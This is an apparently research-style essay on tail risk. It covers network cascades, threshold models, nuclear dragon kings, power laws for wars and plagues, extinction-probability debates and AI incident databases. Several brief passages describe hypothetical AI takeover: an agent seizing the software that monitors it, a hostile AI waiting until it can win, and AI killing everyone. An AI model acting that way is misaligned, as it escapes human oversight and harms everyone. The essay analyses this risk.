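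At the beginning, almost every node has at most one active neighbour. The only nodes that can switch on are therefore those for which one neighbour is enough, which means nodes with at most 1/φ neighbours. Watts calls these nodes vulnerable. If p_k is the share of nodes with k neighbours, and ρ_k is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, a single node can start a cascade across the whole network when

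Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

Dividing both sides by z gives the familiar condition R > 1. A link leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k p_k / z, and that node has k − 1 other links that can pass the change on.

In Watts's main example φ is 0.18, so a node with five neighbours needs one of them to be active and a node with six needs two. By the formula, R is above 1 when z is between about 1.02 and 5.8. With fewer connections, the network is in separate pieces, so a cascade can't spread far. With more connections, most nodes have so many neighbours that one active neighbour isn't enough to activate them.

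R equals 1 at both limits, but cascade sizes are distributed very differently. Near the lower limit, at z = 1.05, Watts found a power law with a tail index of 1/2, as in the branching process. Near the upper limit, at z = 6.14 (the limit is slightly higher in a finite network), the distribution was bimodal. Out of 1,000 trials, 999 produced tiny cascades and one produced a cascade that spread through the entire system.

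The two networks differ in what happens after a cascade starts. In the sparse network, a growing cascade faces the same obstacles as a small one and stops wherever the connections run out. In the dense network, a cascade is hard to start, but as it grows, the remaining nodes have two, three or four active neighbours, and nodes that were stable begin to switch on. Mid-sized cascades are rare there because R rises as a cascade grows, which makes it easier for the cascade to continue.

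Someone who had watched the first few hundred trials on the dense network would probably have called it safe, and Watts found that the shock that set off the giant cascade looked like all the others. His theory can also wrongly imply that a network is safe. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulated cascades well inside the region where the theory rules them out. These occur because a cascade in a finite network can jump from one cluster of vulnerable nodes to another.

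In Watts's model, giving nodes different thresholds makes large cascades possible in more networks, because some well-connected nodes then have low thresholds. But giving nodes very different numbers of neighbours makes the network more stable against random shocks. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) found that adding connections can help or hinder a cascade, depending on how many nodes have low thresholds.

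Watts said there was too little data on cascade sizes to tell which real systems follow a power law and which are bimodal. For AI, the nodes might be companies or automated systems that rely on one another's output. The network would probably be dense if most of them used many of the same services, but the distribution of cascade sizes would also depend on their thresholds. A hospital that can return to paper records after its software fails has a much higher threshold than one that can't.

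If many of the systems run the same model, they can also fail together without any cascade. Suppose a million copies of an AI each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 copies fail every day, and the number rarely moves by more than a hundred. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, all million copies fail together on one day in a thousand, on average, and none fail on the other days. The average is 1,000 failures a day in both cases. A market with many models falls in between, because the size of each disaster depends on how many people use the model that fails. A few very popular models and many with few users could give a smooth tail.

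The quantity to measure is how likely one system is to fail when another has just failed under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues note that shared instructions and model versions can make failures cluster, although their basic formula treats failures as independent. The measurement would have to cover rare conditions, because systems that usually make different mistakes might still share a flaw that makes them fail together in those conditions.

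### Crossing a threshold

Harm can also jump without spreading from one thing to another. A system can behave like a ball resting in a valley that gets shallower as some control variable rises. Eventually the valley merges with the hilltop beside it and disappears, and the ball rolls to another valley, which may be far away. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. A small change in the control variable can move the system a long way, and reversing that change usually doesn't bring it back.

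If the new valley always means damage of about D, then for every severity y up to D, the chance of damage of at least y is the chance that the control variable α passes its threshold α_c. The exceedance curve is therefore flat up to D, so there is a gap between small and huge harms. An AI takeover would have this form if it happened as soon as a system was strong enough and always killed everyone.

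Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that a threshold can instead produce a heavy tail. Damage Y is zero below the threshold and depends on α above it. Whether the tail is heavy depends on how damage changes just past the threshold, and the two possibilities need separate derivations.

Suppose first that damage is greatest right at the threshold and falls as α moves beyond it:

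Y = C / (α − α_c)ᵏ

Damage then exceeds y only if α lands in a narrow strip just past the threshold, of width (C/y)^(1/k). If α has probability density f(α_c) there, the chance of landing in the strip is roughly

P(Y > y) ≈ f(α_c) × (C/y)^(1/k)

This is a power law with a tail index of 1/k, and it doesn't require α to have a heavy tail. For example, suppose α is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.9, and C and k are both 1. The chance of crossing the threshold is 10%, and any crossing causes damage of at least 10. The chance of damage above 100 is 1%, and above 1,000 it is 0.1%.

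Now suppose that damage grows as α moves further past the threshold:

Y = C × (α − α_c)ᵏ

Damage Y exceeds y when α exceeds α_c + (y/C)^(1/k), so the tail of Y depends on the tail of α and the exponent k. If α follows a power law with index b, Y follows one with index b/k. If α has an upper limit, so does Y. If α has an exponential tail, Y has a heavy tail only if damage rises steeply enough past the threshold. When k is 1/2, for example, the tail of Y is even thinner than an exponential.

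Perrier's theorem combines these two cases as if they were one, although no single system can fit both. In the theorem, Y exceeds y when α exceeds α_c by some offset. Perrier first states that this offset shrinks to zero as y grows, which fits damage that diverges at the threshold. A few lines later, Perrier makes the offset proportional to a positive power of y, so it grows without limit, which fits damage that increases past the threshold.

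The inequality in the diverging case also points the wrong way. The most severe damage comes from values of α below the edge of the narrow strip, but the theorem counts the values above it. This affects the paper's main conclusion, that the chance of extreme damage is effectively the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. In the numerical example, Perrier's version would put the chance of damage above 1,000 close to 10%, a hundred times the correct figure. The chance of crossing is only an upper limit on the chance of extreme damage. (It does equal the chance of damage D in the simple jump, where every crossing does the same harm.)

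The paper's worked example also doesn't support a heavy tail unless the control variable already has one. It uses the potential V = x³ − αx, whose stable state, x = √(α/3), grows smoothly from zero, so nothing diverges at the threshold. Below the threshold there is no stable state, although the argument requires a safe one. Perrier's practical advice, to find the critical variables and keep them well away from their thresholds, doesn't depend on the theorem and still makes sense.

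Feedback in AI research could plausibly multiply progress by a factor that diverges as the strength of the feedback, r, rises toward 1. Suppose each unit of AI progress speeds up research enough to produce r further units. The total is then 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The feedback doubles the original progress when r is 0.5, multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9, and multiplies it by a hundred when r is 0.99. If r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that the multiplier is at least g is 1/g, a power law with a tail index of 1.

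If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until hardware, electricity or ideas run out. If a forecaster gives that a 20% chance, their forecast of AI ability has a smooth tail plus a separate peak containing 20% of the probability. The position of the peak depends on where those limits lie. Forecasting harm also requires an assumption about how damage depends on ability. Very capable AI might cause no more deaths than mediocre AI if people can control both.

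To estimate r, researchers would need to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and whether that effect is growing or shrinking. Perrier suggests that the control variable could be computing power, data, how much a system acts on its own or the strength of attacks on it, but doesn't choose or measure one.

### Dragon kings and nuclear accidents

If runaway processes exist, some past disasters should be larger than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Didier Sornette, a risk researcher at ETH Zurich, calls such events dragon kings if a different mechanism, such as an accident getting out of control, produced them. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) shows how this could happen, using a model in which cascades above the critical point produce a separate peak of very large events.

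Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for dragon kings, events too large to fit the distribution of the smaller ones, among 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. They counted any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, the costs follow a power law with an extremely heavy tail (a tail index of about 0.55). The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

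Radiation releases show a clearer sign of a gap. The researchers had figures for 33 accidents, scored on a scale where each step up means ten times as much radiation. Releases that scored between 2 and 5 fit a power law. Only four accidents scored above 5 (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym), and all four scored between 7 and 8. Under the power law fitted to the smaller releases, only about a quarter of accidents that scored above 5 would also score above 7.

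Wheatley and colleagues compared a single power law with a power law plus a separate bell curve for the largest releases. The two-part model fitted better (p = 0.04). Their explanation, that beyond a certain point a series of failures makes an accident uncontrollable, is reasonable. But the test used only 15 accidents, and the researchers had already seen the cluster of four when they chose the model. One more accident with a score of 6 would have weakened the result considerably.

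The evidence from costs is weaker. A test of the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of about 0.1, and the researchers kept a power law for the costs, though some of their forecasts used a heavier tail at the top. A related paper, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), concluded that the largest accidents are dragon kings in both cost and radiation, but noted that the shape of the data made its tests less powerful.

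One reason for the difference is that the financial cost of an accident doesn't depend only on how much radiation it releases. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym were among the four largest releases but did not cause financial damage on the same scale. Similarly, the number of computers that a runaway AI system controls might be bimodal while the number of deaths is not, because deaths also depend on what those computers run and how quickly people can disconnect them.

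The nuclear data also suggest that safety measures can change the shape of the distribution. After 1980, the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail changed from exponential to a power law. Wheatley and colleagues link the change to reforms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and suggest that better controls may suppress moderate accidents while leaving rare extreme ones, or even making them more frequent. They also think the industry began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety hadn't changed.

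An AI system would be prone to dragon kings if a large enough failure disabled the means of stopping it. For example, an agent might gain control of the software that monitors it, which would make every later failure harder to contain. To estimate from data how large a failure must be to have this effect, researchers would need a record of many failures, including several above that size. The nuclear industry took nearly seventy years to produce four such failures. No one would be left to record human extinction, so evidence for a peak in the distribution at extinction has to come from the mechanism that would cause it.

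## How large were past disasters, and can their pattern be extended to AI?

Records of wars and plagues show how quickly probability falls as disasters get larger, at least up to the size of the Second World War. The records can't include a human extinction, but some people in the AI debate extend the same rate of decline to eight billion deaths and conclude that extinction is very unlikely. Others think AI is too different from earlier hazards for that rate to apply.

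### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data include only battle deaths, which range from 1,000 per war, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the density exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07, so the tail index is 0.53. At that index, a war that reaches any given size above that minimum has about a 30% chance of ending up at least ten times larger. To check the fit, Clauset drew many artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve, and 78% of them matched it worse than the real wars did. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. At that rate, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World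 War.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) goes back much further, covering 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, including civilians. The tail index was 0.67 for the raw death tolls and 0.63 when each toll was scaled up to today's population. Conflicts with at least 500,000 deaths came 24 years apart on average, those with at least 5 million 93 years apart, and those with at least 50 million 346 years apart. Each tenfold rise in deaths made the wait nearly four times longer, which corresponds to a similar index of just under 0.6.

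Ancient death tolls are unreliable. Historians estimate that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their analysis with tolls drawn at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and the index hardly changed.

The index is much more sensitive to what counts as one disaster. Historians, for example, count a century or more of fighting as "the Mongol invasions". *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports density exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars and about 2.5 for the separate attacks and battles within a war, which correspond to tail indices of 0.5 to 0.7 and about 1.5. A war has a 20–30% chance of growing tenfold, while an attack or battle within a war has about a 3% chance. If AI systems carried out long campaigns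 of attacks, counting each attack as a disaster would make the tail look much thinner than counting each campaign as one.

Wars seem to reach such different sizes because their yearly deaths rise and fall by multiples. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In civil wars, a tenfold increase was about as common as a tenfold decrease. But very large civil wars tended to calm down, which limited their final size, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating. The finding on wars between states rests on only 97 yearly ratios, compared with 1,415 for civil wars. Still, the contrast suggests that two kinds of war can follow similar rules at small sizes but differ in how likely they are to become very large.

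Curves other than a power law can also fit the sizes of past wars. An early version of González-Val's *War Size Distribution* (2014) reported strong support for a power law, but the revised version (2015) found only moderate support and could not reject a lognormal. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and a wide lognormal is almost straight over several factors of ten before it bends down. The two curves can therefore fit every recorded war about equally well but give very different probabilities for a war that kills billions.

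### Epidemics and the largest catastrophes

The evidence on epidemics is weaker because there are fewer of them. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC with more than 1,000 deaths each. The median toll was 76,000, but a few plagues were so much larger than the rest that the mean was 4.9 million. For the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated an index of 0.62.

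*Tail risk of contagious diseases* estimated the inverse of the tail index at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That gives a 95% range for the index of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. An epidemic's chance of growing tenfold is 42% at the low end of that range and 2% at the high end. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a truncated lognormal could explain them equally well.

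*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Above that size, the frequency of events that kill at least a share r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, so catastrophes that kill at least 10% come about once every 500 years.

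A frequency proportional to 1/r is a power law with a tail index of 1, so the tail is thinner than for wars alone. But at a rate of 0.002 a year, only about one catastrophe since 1500 would have killed a tenth of humanity, so this part of the curve depends on very few events. The curve is flatter at smaller sizes. Catastrophes that killed at least 0.1% of humanity came at about 0.08 a year, four times as often as those that killed 1%, which corresponds to an index of 0.6. Part of the flattening may come from small catastrophes that nobody recorded. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely, because the number of known catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines.

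| Disasters | Sizes used | Tail index | Chance of growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between states (Clauset) | Over 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 30% |
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | Over 25,000 deaths | 0.67 | 22% |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | Over 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 24% |
| All catastrophes (Steinhardt) | Over 1% of humanity | 1 | 10% |

These indices are all at or below the bottom of the range of 1 to 2 that Newman found for most power laws in nature. When the index is 1 or less, the average size of a disaster is infinite unless something limits the largest ones. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, and the shape of the curve near that limit matters more than small differences between the indices.

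### A 239% chance of losing a tenth of humanity

Vasco Grilo, who has written a series of forum posts on extinction risk, used the war data to challenge Michael Dickens, who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause extinction. Dickens's rough estimates included a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years, assuming that extinction would soon follow superintelligence. Dickens accepted the 6% as a fair reading.

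Grilo then worked backwards. Studies of battle deaths had found a mean "tail index" of 1.60, so a disaster should have a chance of 0.1 to the power 1.60, or 2.5%, of growing tenfold. If 6% is the chance that everyone dies, the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies would be

0.06 / 0.025 = 2.39

or 239%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, Grilo took this as a sign that 6% was far too high.

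The 1.60 comes from *How bad could a war get?*, by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, who reviewed six papers and a book and found estimates from 1.35 to 1.74. But 1.60 is the exponent of the density, and Grilo's calculation requires the exponent of the exceedance curve, which is smaller by one. Clare and Martin write the law as P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and note that its mean is infinite when α is below 2, which is the threshold for a density exponent; the threshold for an exceedance curve is 1. Clauset's 1.53 is also a density exponent and lies within their range. González-Val estimated the exponent of the exceedance curve and always found it to be below 1.

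Clare and Martin quote probabilities from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller that support the same conclusion. Braumoeller's curve gives a war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The second probability is 6% of the first. That ratio implies an index of about 0.51 if the Second World War counts as 16.6 million battle deaths, or about 0.68 if it counts as 65 million total deaths. With an index of 1.60, the second probability would be at most 0.14% of the first.

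Clare and Martin explain α by saying that an event twice as large is 2^α times less likely. This is right for events of exactly that size but wrong for events of at least that size. The symbol was also missing from the sentence that gives the range in the displayed text, and a commenter suggested that the missing words were "tail index".

With an index of 0.60, a disaster has a 25% chance of growing tenfold. The chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity becomes 0.06 / 0.25, or about 24%. That forecast is gloomy but possible, so the contradiction Grilo found at that size disappears.

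The problem returns for smaller disasters. The same calculation gives a 95% chance that AI kills at least 1% of humanity within ten years, and 379% for at least 0.1%, or 8 million people. A figure above 100% can still make sense as an expected number of separate disasters, here almost four. But the curve also implies more than 800 AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths each in ten years, compared with about five new wars between states at the historical rate. So Grilo was right that a 6% chance of extinction within ten years doesn't fit a power law shaped like that of wars, although the mismatch is much less severe than the 239% figure implies.

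Dickens thought power laws often suit mixtures of many different events, such as deaths from all causes, but saw no reason why the outcome of superintelligence should follow one. In the model Dickens considered most likely, superintelligent AI "either kills 100% of people or it kills no people". Dickens still thought a disaster that killed only a tenth of humanity was possible. For example, a country might give an AI control of its nuclear weapons, and the AI might bomb a number of cities. Dickens put the chance of something like that within ten years at around 1 in 1,000.

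With these numbers, the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity is about 6.1%, including a 6% chance of extinction. The escalation probability from a tenth of humanity to everyone is therefore 98%, compared with 25% under the corrected power law. Under the power law, the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors is 18%, which is 180 times Dickens's figure of 0.1%.

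Grilo's method can't settle that disagreement because it calculates the chance of a smaller disaster from the chance of extinction, which works only if one process produces both. If accidents and misuse follow a power law while a takeover kills everyone, the probability of a takeover doesn't indicate how many accidents to expect. Dickens's reply is only as strong as the case for an all-or-nothing takeover, which depends on a hostile AI waiting until it can win.

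### How far to trust a very small probability

Grilo's own estimates were far lower. Grilo put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million. A separate calculation fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes from the prediction platform Metaculus and extended the curve to extinction. It gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100.

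Dickens replied that even someone with 99% confidence in this model should get most of their probability of extinction from other models. If the model's 0.004% gets 99% of the weight and Dickens's 30% gets the remaining 1%, the combined chance is about 0.3%, nearly all of it from the second model. But any alarming theory could raise the total in the same way, so giving the second model 1% of the weight requires a separate argument for it.

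Dickens also said that uncertainty about the index should raise the estimate. With an index of 1, one in 8,000 disasters that kill at least 1 million people would kill 8 billion, because that is 8,000 times as many deaths. If the index is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average chance is about 1 in 180, which is 45 times higher, because the lower index raises the chance far more than the higher one reduces it. This objection doesn't depend on a special theory of AI, and it applies to any extrapolation that uses a single best estimate of the index.

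Grilo answered that power laws overestimate the probability of extinction, because the real probability of exceeding a given death toll must fall to zero at the size of the population. Under a power law, a disaster that has killed 8 billion people is as likely to reach 16 billion deaths as one that has killed 4 billion is to reach 8 billion.

Grilo had a similar argument with Stephen Clare about war. Using Braumoeller's power law, Clare had estimated just under a 1% chance that a war would cause human extinction this century. Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst years of war since 1816. The median estimate from the 100 that fitted best was an annual extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴.

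Clare accepted that the original estimate was too high, but thought Grilo had overcorrected. An annual risk that small means that war would cause extinction less than once every 15 trillion years on average. Clare doubted that anyone could justify such a low number in a world with over 12,000 nuclear warheads and continuing research on biological weapons. Someone who started from it would need an absurd amount of evidence to take the risk seriously. Clare also argued that the Second World War was so large partly because of machine guns, bombs and globalisation, and that newer technology may have shifted the distribution again.

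Grilo replied that the number was a starting point based on past wars, which anyone could adjust using what they knew about weapons. Grilo added that an annual risk as high as Clare's implied at least a 14.8% chance of extinction once a war had killed a tenth of humanity in a year, which seemed far too high to Grilo. Clare found this persuasive and accepted that the original estimate might be ten times too high. Even a tenth of Clare's estimate would be nearly 200 million times Grilo's.

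Most of the gap comes from how Grilo combined the models. The median of the 100 distributions gives an annual extinction probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, while their mean gives 0.132%, about 20 billion times more. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme models determine the mean. But if each model could be true, the overall probability of extinction is their weighted mean, and a median discards the models in which extinction is likely. It is better to give implausible models little weight, and explain why, than to ignore them.

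Humanity's survival can rule out some of the extreme models. Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) ran a similar analysis on conflicts since 1400, and the most pessimistic 5% of the models gave an annual extinction risk of at least 5.02%. At that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the six centuries covered. But the 0.132% annual risk from the earlier analysis would have left a 45% chance, so survival alone can't rule it out.

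In the 2024 analysis, Grilo also fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years, measured by the share of humanity killed in conflict. The curve became much steeper above about 0.1% of humanity a year. Fitting only the 32 worst years gave an annual chance of extinction of about 1 in 100 billion.

This may come from how the data were prepared, although it looks like direct evidence that the curve bends down long before extinction. Early records are incomplete, so Grilo scaled up the older death tolls using estimates from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called his estimates "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The adjustment multiplies deaths during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) by 11 or 12 and shifts the worst years from the two world wars to the early seventeenth century.

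The 30 worst years in the adjusted data all lie between 0.6% and 1% of humanity. If most of them belong to the Thirty Years' War, as seems likely, they are closer to one observation than to thirty. A single long war with similar tolls each year would make the curve drop steeply just above those tolls, whatever the chance of a larger war. Clare had raised a related objection to the earlier analysis, that years within a war aren't independent. Grilo defended yearly figures on the grounds that a war can kill as many people as were alive at its start without causing extinction, if it lasts long enough for births to replace them. That is a fair point about slow wars, but it has little bearing on a disaster that kills everyone within months.

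Clare's suggestion that technology has shifted the distribution is hard to test, because even a real change would take a very long time to detect. There were 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, and five between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The lower rate would have to continue for about another century to be statistically convincing evidence of a change. We therefore can't yet tell from the record whether nuclear weapons have made very large wars more or less likely, and if AI changed the risk, we couldn't detect that for decades either.

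### What to compare AI with

All of these estimates assume that AI belongs in the same group as the disasters that produced the data. A reader of Grilo's work on war asked whether the same method could prove AI safe by counting deaths from cars and factory machines. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, that advanced AI is more like a new species than a car, and that an annual risk of around 10⁻¹³ would make no sense for AI. But Grilo still considered past wars and terrorist attacks a strong reason to doubt that an AI war or an AI terrorist attack would kill everyone.

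Cirillo and Taleb give a statistical reason to keep such groups apart. One car crash doesn't cause a thousand others, so the yearly total stays close to its average, whereas an outbreak of disease can grow by several factors of ten because each infection can cause more. Like the record of car crashes, a long record of deaths from isolated AI faults could be very accurate and still contain no information about a failure that spreads.

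Zach Freitas-Groff compared several such groups. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* looks for a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070, and the results differ enormously from one comparison to the next:

| Comparison | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction risks, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0% | 0.056% |
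| Serious incidents with current AI, extended to 8 billion deaths | 0% | 0.104% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% |
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0% | 67% |

The second row, like Grilo's 0.004%, comes from extending a curve from small AI failures, and Freitas-Groff calls it a "tenuous and poor fit". The row for inventions is less solid than it looks. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a formula that gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. The result depends almost entirely on how many inventions someone thinks once seemed threatening.

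Freitas-Groff's starting estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the comparison, and are meant to be raised or lowered in light of other arguments. The highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the choice of comparison matters far more than whether the tail index of wars is 0.53 or 0.67.

Steinhardt instead looks at what past catastrophes had in common. Being a new technology shouldn't by itself raise the estimate of AI's risk much, since people have invented many technologies and none has yet killed 1% of humanity. The causes that did were either large from the start, like a change in climate, or able to grow, like a disease that copies itself or an army that coordinates. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and work together, and they may seek power. On this view AI belongs with plagues and wars, for which the tail index is 1 or lower, and the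 main remaining question is how their distribution behaves for the largest events.

### Near eight billion deaths

In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the largest known conflict relative to population is China's Three Kingdoms wars, which killed about 19% of humanity. The curve has no data beyond that point, and it must end at the number of people alive. There are at least three ways to end it.

One option is to count every predicted death toll larger than the world's population as extinction, as the hypothetical power-law forecast did. This is correct if the hazard would kill the last survivors as easily as the first victims.

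Cirillo and Taleb chose a curve that bends. They assume that a quantity z follows a power law, and that it determines the number of deaths y through a formula that, for a small minimum size, amounts to

y = N × (1 − e^(−z/N))

where N is the world's population. It is natural to think of z as the strength of the disaster. A weak disaster kills about z people. A stronger one wastes part of its strength, because each extra unit kills the same share of the people still alive and there are fewer of them left. A disaster with a strength of 8 billion kills 63% of humanity. Bombs that fall at random would behave like this, since many would hit places already in ruins.

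The third way is to keep the power law but discard every disaster larger than the population, as if something always prevented such disasters. The curve then falls to zero much more abruptly at the limit.

The table shows the chance that a disaster which has already killed at least a tenth of humanity goes on to reach each higher toll. It uses an index of 0.6.

| Share of humanity killed | Same strength to the end | Weakens as people die | Oversized disasters discarded |
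|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 27% | 16% | 2.2% |
| At least 99% | 25% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All but 8,000 people | 25% | 5% | 1 in 5 million |

At the sizes for which there are good data, the three curves are almost identical. In all of them, a war that kills 0.1% of humanity has a 24% or 25% chance of growing to kill 1%. No plausible amount of data on past wars would be enough to tell the curves apart, but the chance that almost everyone dies differs by a factor of more than a million. Anyone who extends a power law to extinction therefore has to choose one of these endings, or a similar one, for reasons other than the data on past wars.

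There are reasons to expect the largest wars to be smaller than a power law predicts. Clare and Martin report that Arden Koehler of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thought a war was unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of humanity. They also discuss a theory that public pressure and the difficulty of managing so many armies and fronts limit the size of the largest wars, but they don't find it fully convincing. The war of 1864–1870 may have killed more than half the population of Paraguay, so very heavy losses don't always end a war early. Clare and Martin found no strong technical reason why a war with modern weapons would have to stop short of extinction.

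How long species last is indirect evidence that most past hazards did weaken. If Steinhardt's 1/r rule held all the way to the limit, extinction would come at a tenth of the rate for catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity, or once in 5,000 years. The fossil record suggests that a typical species lasts about a million years, 200 times longer. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most species, which should make them harder to wipe out by natural causes.

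Predators and diseases are also usually limited by the harm they do. A predator that eats most of its prey goes hungry, and its own numbers fall before it can kill the rest. A disease that kills most of its hosts has fewer left to infect. Steinhardt finds that both usually cause extinctions only when this feedback is missing. Rats and pigs wiped out island birds that had no defences against them. Early humans helped to kill off most of the large mammals of the Americas and Australia. Because people ate many other things, their numbers stayed high even as these mammals became rare. A disease can drive one species to extinction if the disease survives in another species.

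Present-day AI systems depend on human workers for their electricity, chips and repairs, so a disaster that killed most people would soon stop the machines too. In that respect AI is like a predator with one kind of prey, so the curve for AI accidents should bend down before extinction. An AI that could run power stations and chip factories on its own would not have that limit. If it also had a reason to kill everyone, it would not weaken as the number of survivors fell, and the probability would be concentrated at extinction, as Dickens expects.

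## What do recorded AI incidents show about the size of harm so far?

Wars and plagues are a guide to AI only if AI resembles them, but AI also has its own record of harm. Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI and have rated most of the incidents as minor. The ratings are rough, and the record is far too short to show how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills millions.

### News reports turned into data

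The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news stories about harm from AI. Its editors group stories about the same event into one incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes their definition of an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. An incident can therefore enter the database without proof that AI caused it or that anyone was hurt.

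By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, writes that 148 of those numbers had been added since the start of May, some of them for older events. The batch also includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo, which reflects where the editors were looking as well as what went wrong there.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026. Software finds the news stories and writes the entries. In an earlier count, 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. One entry, about proposed American penalties for building superintelligent AI, lists death as a type of harm, although nobody had died. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studied 1,901 incidents from both databases and a third, AIAAIC, after merging duplicate records.

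In *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the news stories about each incident and rates its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy.

MIT FutureTech used a similar five-level scale with numerical limits in a survey of experts. One to 99 deaths count as level 3, and larger tolls up to a million as level 4. Financial losses reach level 2 at $10,000 and level 5 at $100 billion. The tracker's limits may differ.

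### How many incidents are severe?

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents that they exported from the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5. Environmental damage is rarer still, with only one incident given a direct rating above negligible in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*.

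In two smaller sets of ratings, most incidents are also near the bottom of the scale. Annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, rated the overall harm of 99 incidents for the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars.

| Ratings | Incidents | Negligible | Highest level on the scale |
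|---|---|---|---|
| MIT tracker, direct financial harm | 1,498 | 1,166 (78%) | 10 (0.7%) |
| CSET annotators, overall harm | 99, of which 16 unclear | 46 (46%) | 6 (6%) |
| Self-driving cars, overall impact | 75 | 33 (44%) | 0 |

These counts can't give a tail index because the levels rank incidents without specifying how far apart they are. At most 332 incidents in the tracker had a financial rating above 1. If the survey's limits applied, the count would fall from 332 at $10,000 to 10 at $100 billion, where level 5 begins, implying an index of about 0.22. Those ten AI incidents would then have cost a total of at least a trillion dollars, which is very hard to believe. If level 5 began at $100 million instead, the same counts would imply an index of 0.38.

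Some of the ten may be mistakes. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. If the model wrongly gave the top rating to one incident in a hundred, it would produce 15 false catastrophes, more than the total it found.

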